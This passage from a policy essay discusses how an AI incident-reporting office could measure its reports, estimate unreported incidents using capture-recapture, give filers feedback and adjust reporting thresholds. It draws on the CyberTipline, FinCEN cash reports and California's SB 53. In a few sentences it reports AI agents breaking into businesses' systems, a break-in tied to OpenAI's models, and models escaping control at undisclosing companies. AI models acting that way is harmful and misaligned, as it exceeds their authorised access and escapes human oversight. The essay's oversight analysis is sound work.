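Arrests are too narrow a measure for the CyberTipline. One arrest can follow from several reports, and a report can lead police to a child without leading to a prosecution. A federal official told the Stanford researchers that the tipline is "like a 911 system", in which not every call needs to end in court. The arrest rate also leaves out the notices NCMEC sends asking platforms to review or remove material. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 of these in 2025, and the images or videos came down in an average of 2.6 days.

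A low rate can also mean that there are too few investigators. Many of the people the Stanford researchers interviewed believed that more than 5% of reports would reveal someone abusing a child if police investigated them fully. Nobody knows whether they are right, but the police could find out by fully investigating a random sample of reports. The Stanford Internet Observatory recommended research linking reports to arrests and to the identification of victims.

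None of this proves that the unused reports were worth collecting. To show waste, an auditor has to find a kind of report that investigators rarely use and could do without. The $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. The higher threshold would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. But if investigators opened reports on small and large transactions equally often, it would also have removed about 8 million of the 9 million reports they opened.

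GAO therefore recommended studying which reports go unused before changing the limit, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). GAO also recommended dropping burdensome fields that investigators rarely use and setting performance goals for these reports. FinCEN had no such goals, and it agreed with the recommendations.

GAO's study was harder because FinCEN doesn't track what happens to reports after other agencies download them. Nine federal agencies had agreements to download reports, and GAO analysed access records from five. An AI office should record from the start who opens each report and whether the report contributed to a decision, including for reports shared with other authorities.

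### Estimating what the office missed

The example office randomly checks 215 low-ranked incidents a year, about 1 in 30, so finding one serious incident suggests that the ranking missed about 30 serious incidents, though the uncertainty is large. If the analysts find none in a year, they can be 95% confident only that the ranking missed fewer than about 90. If they find none in three years, the upper limit falls to about 30 a year.

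The analysts who do these reviews should not know which cases came from the random sample. Otherwise they may expect to find nothing and read less carefully.

Random checks can't reveal incidents that nobody reported. To find those, the office needs to compare its reports with a second list from a different source. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a new catch is marked.

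Suppose a press-based database lists 40 serious incidents, and 25 of them are among the 71 that the office knows about. The office therefore knows about 62.5% of the incidents on the press list. If it knows about the same share of all serious incidents, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{71 \times 40}{25} \approx 114$$

| Serious incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported, and found by the office | 71 |
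| Reported, but ranked too low for review | 13 |
| Never reported | About 30 |
| Total | About 114 |

A perfect ranking would find only 13 more serious incidents, while more than twice as many were never reported to the office. The office would probably gain more from inspecting companies than from improving its ranking software. But the lists are so short that the estimates could be well off by chance alone. The true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 135, and the number never reported anywhere from 10 to 50.

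The office wouldn't know the figure of 84 in advance, but the press list can help estimate it too. Staff should search the office's unread reports for the 15 press incidents that the analysts hadn't recognised as serious. In this example, they would expect to find about five. The other ten would be incidents that companies never reported.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. The table shows how much the estimate changes if this assumption is wrong, or if the lists contain errors.

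| Situation | Office's list | Press list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 71 | 40 | 25 | 114 |
| Journalists mostly learn of incidents that companies also report | 71 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Journalists mostly find incidents that companies hide | 71 | 40 | 15 | 189 |
| The office fails to match five incidents that are on both lists | 71 | 40 | 20 | 142 |
| The office removes ten press incidents that were not serious | 71 | 30 | 25 | 85 |

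The estimate of 81 is below the 84 incidents that companies reported, so it can't be right. Underestimates like this are likely with AI incidents because much of the press coverage in 2026 followed companies' own announcements. Severity also makes the lists overlap, since a death is more likely than a minor injury to be both reported and covered by the press. The method also can't count incidents that have no chance of appearing on either list, which may include those in a company's internal tests.

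The office should therefore look for sources that don't depend on the companies, such as court filings, hospital records and reports from businesses whose systems AI agents have broken into. With three lists of incidents, it can use the third to check whether the other two overlap more than expected.

Outside investigators can help too, but only if the company doesn't control what they examine. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, investigated OpenAI's break-in with the company's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to examining the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. California may soon have more people who could do this work. The governor has ordered state agencies to speed up two new laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations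 that assess AI systems and the other a public register of AI auditors.

### Giving filers feedback

Companies can improve their reports only if they know what is wrong with them. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance. In its 2025 data, it also named 12 companies that had filed at least 100 reports and whose reports mostly didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence took place. In the first months of 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from three of them: Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI.

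Senator Grassley's inquiry also covered all three companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to NCMEC's feedback. Still, most of the faults were easy to fix once a company decided to do so.

A company appears on NCMEC's list only if more than half of its reports were inadequate, so the list doesn't penalise companies for filing more. But a company that sends a million inadequate reports out of ten million wouldn't appear on it, even though it causes far more work than one that sends 60 out of 100. A scorecard should give both the share and the number of inadequate reports.

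The greater danger is that companies improve their scores by reporting less. Suppose a company files 20 reports and the office finds five of them useful, a score of 25%. The next year it has a similar set of events but leaves out the 10 weakest reports. Its score rises to 40%, but the office misses one useful report. Inspectors could catch this by examining a random sample of the events that each large company decided not to report.

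High report counts can also hurt a company's reputation. Techdirt argues that journalists and politicians treat a platform's large number of CyberTipline reports as proof that it isn't doing enough, which gives platforms a reason to report less. An AI office that publishes counts should put a warning next to them, as NHTSA did with its crash data.

If the office's software rejects incomplete reports of minor incidents, the office should check how many of them companies complete and resubmit. Suppose it rejects 500 in a year and companies resubmit 400. Staff should phone the companies about some of the other 100, because a few may describe real problems that somebody did not have time to finish reporting.

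The quickest feedback to give is a short code telling the company what happened to its report, such as "acted on", "already known" or "not reportable". At one minute each, coding 12,000 reports would take 200 hours, as long as 33 full reviews. This would be worthwhile if it reduced the number of low-value reports by about 7%, which would save the same amount of time on first passes.

The office could also publish a few good reports with the names removed, and explain which details helped its analysts. The Stanford researchers similarly proposed that an organisation other than NCMEC publish a list of the most important fields for CyberTipline reports. Companies may copy the wording of the examples, especially if a language model drafts their reports, so the examples should draw attention to facts that a company has to look up, such as the exact model version.

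### Changing a threshold without losing sight of what it excludes

A reporting threshold can become outdated if nobody updates it. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions covers much smaller sums in real terms than it did in 1972, and the number of reports has risen by about 62% since fiscal 2002. A fixed review date would at least have forced someone to decide whether to keep the threshold. Arnold and Llerena argue that AI regulators should have limited powers to adjust what companies report, because some kinds of incident will matter less once experts understand them.

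Narrowing a threshold is risky because the office stops receiving the evidence that would show it had made a mistake. Suppose the example office wants to stop collecting a category of minor incident that produces 3,000 reports a year, of which about three are serious. This would save 750 hours of first passes. The office could make the change safely in four steps:

1. It announces a two-year trial and publishes its reasons.
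2. Companies keep a record of the excluded incidents and send the office a random one in ten.
3. Analysts give these 300 reports a first pass, which takes 75 hours a year.
4. If they find two or more serious incidents in a year, the office reviews the change immediately. Otherwise it decides at the end of the trial.

If the category is still as safe as before, a year's sample has only about a 4% chance of containing two serious incidents. If the category has become ten times as dangerous, the chance is 80%. The office would still save 675 hours, enough for about 112 more full reviews. This assumes that analysts can recognise a serious incident on a first pass, so they should also review a few of the 300 in full.

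The rules should specify what happens if nobody makes a decision by the review date. If the change narrowed the reporting threshold, the safer default is to return to the old one. Sampling should continue even if the office makes the change permanent, because a new kind of AI system could make a previously harmless category dangerous.

When a threshold is widened, companies should mark which part of the definition made each event reportable. The office can then count the reports that the new wording added, judge how many were useful, and keep comparing the older categories from year to year. Without these labels, it could not tell whether a rise in reports after California widens its law came from more incidents or from the broader definition.

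### What the AI regimes have shown so far

California has the oldest of the American laws, but its first results are not yet public. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's official register, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no reports filed so far.

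The office's report may contain little. SB 53 requires it to be anonymous and aggregated, which is difficult when only a few developers file. If there was only one incident, readers may guess which developer reported it, and if the office removes enough detail to prevent this, readers will learn almost nothing. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a developer's report has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office therefore can't analyse causes or delays in detection unless developers volunteer the information.

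Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes large developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries won't give the public the missing information, because developers submit them confidentially and the office must limit access to staff who need them.

Lawmakers have had to judge SB 53 without these figures. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. OpenAI's witness there still could not say whether the attack on Hugging Face legally counted as a loss of control, 20 days after the company had publicly linked its models to the attack, according to CalMatters' transcript. An office that records only how quickly reports arrive would not notice a company that takes longer than SB 53's 15-day reporting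 deadline to decide whether to file.

If California's first report shows no incidents, that could mean nothing serious happened, developers failed to notice incidents, they kept quiet about them, or the definition of an incident was too narrow. The definition is at least part of the explanation, since state officials have confirmed that it didn't cover the best-known break-in of 2026. KQED points out that nobody knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Comparing two lists of incidents wouldn't help here, because the method needs some incidents to appear on both.

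According to *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, the California Assembly held a hearing on the law's results on 27 October, less than ten months after it took effect and without waiting for the report. The same committee did not review a 2021 law on charity fundraising until February 2026. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It doesn't require a similar review of the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition needs it most.

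*Trust but Verify* describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. To serve that purpose, the January report should give the number of reports the office received under each part of the definition, including any zeros. It should also say how many reports didn't meet the definition, and how many incidents the office first heard about from someone other than the company required to report them. The office could publish these totals without revealing a company's secrets.

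There is even less evidence on the other regimes. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed its EU report about the German wiki on time, because the Commission hasn't disclosed when it received the report.
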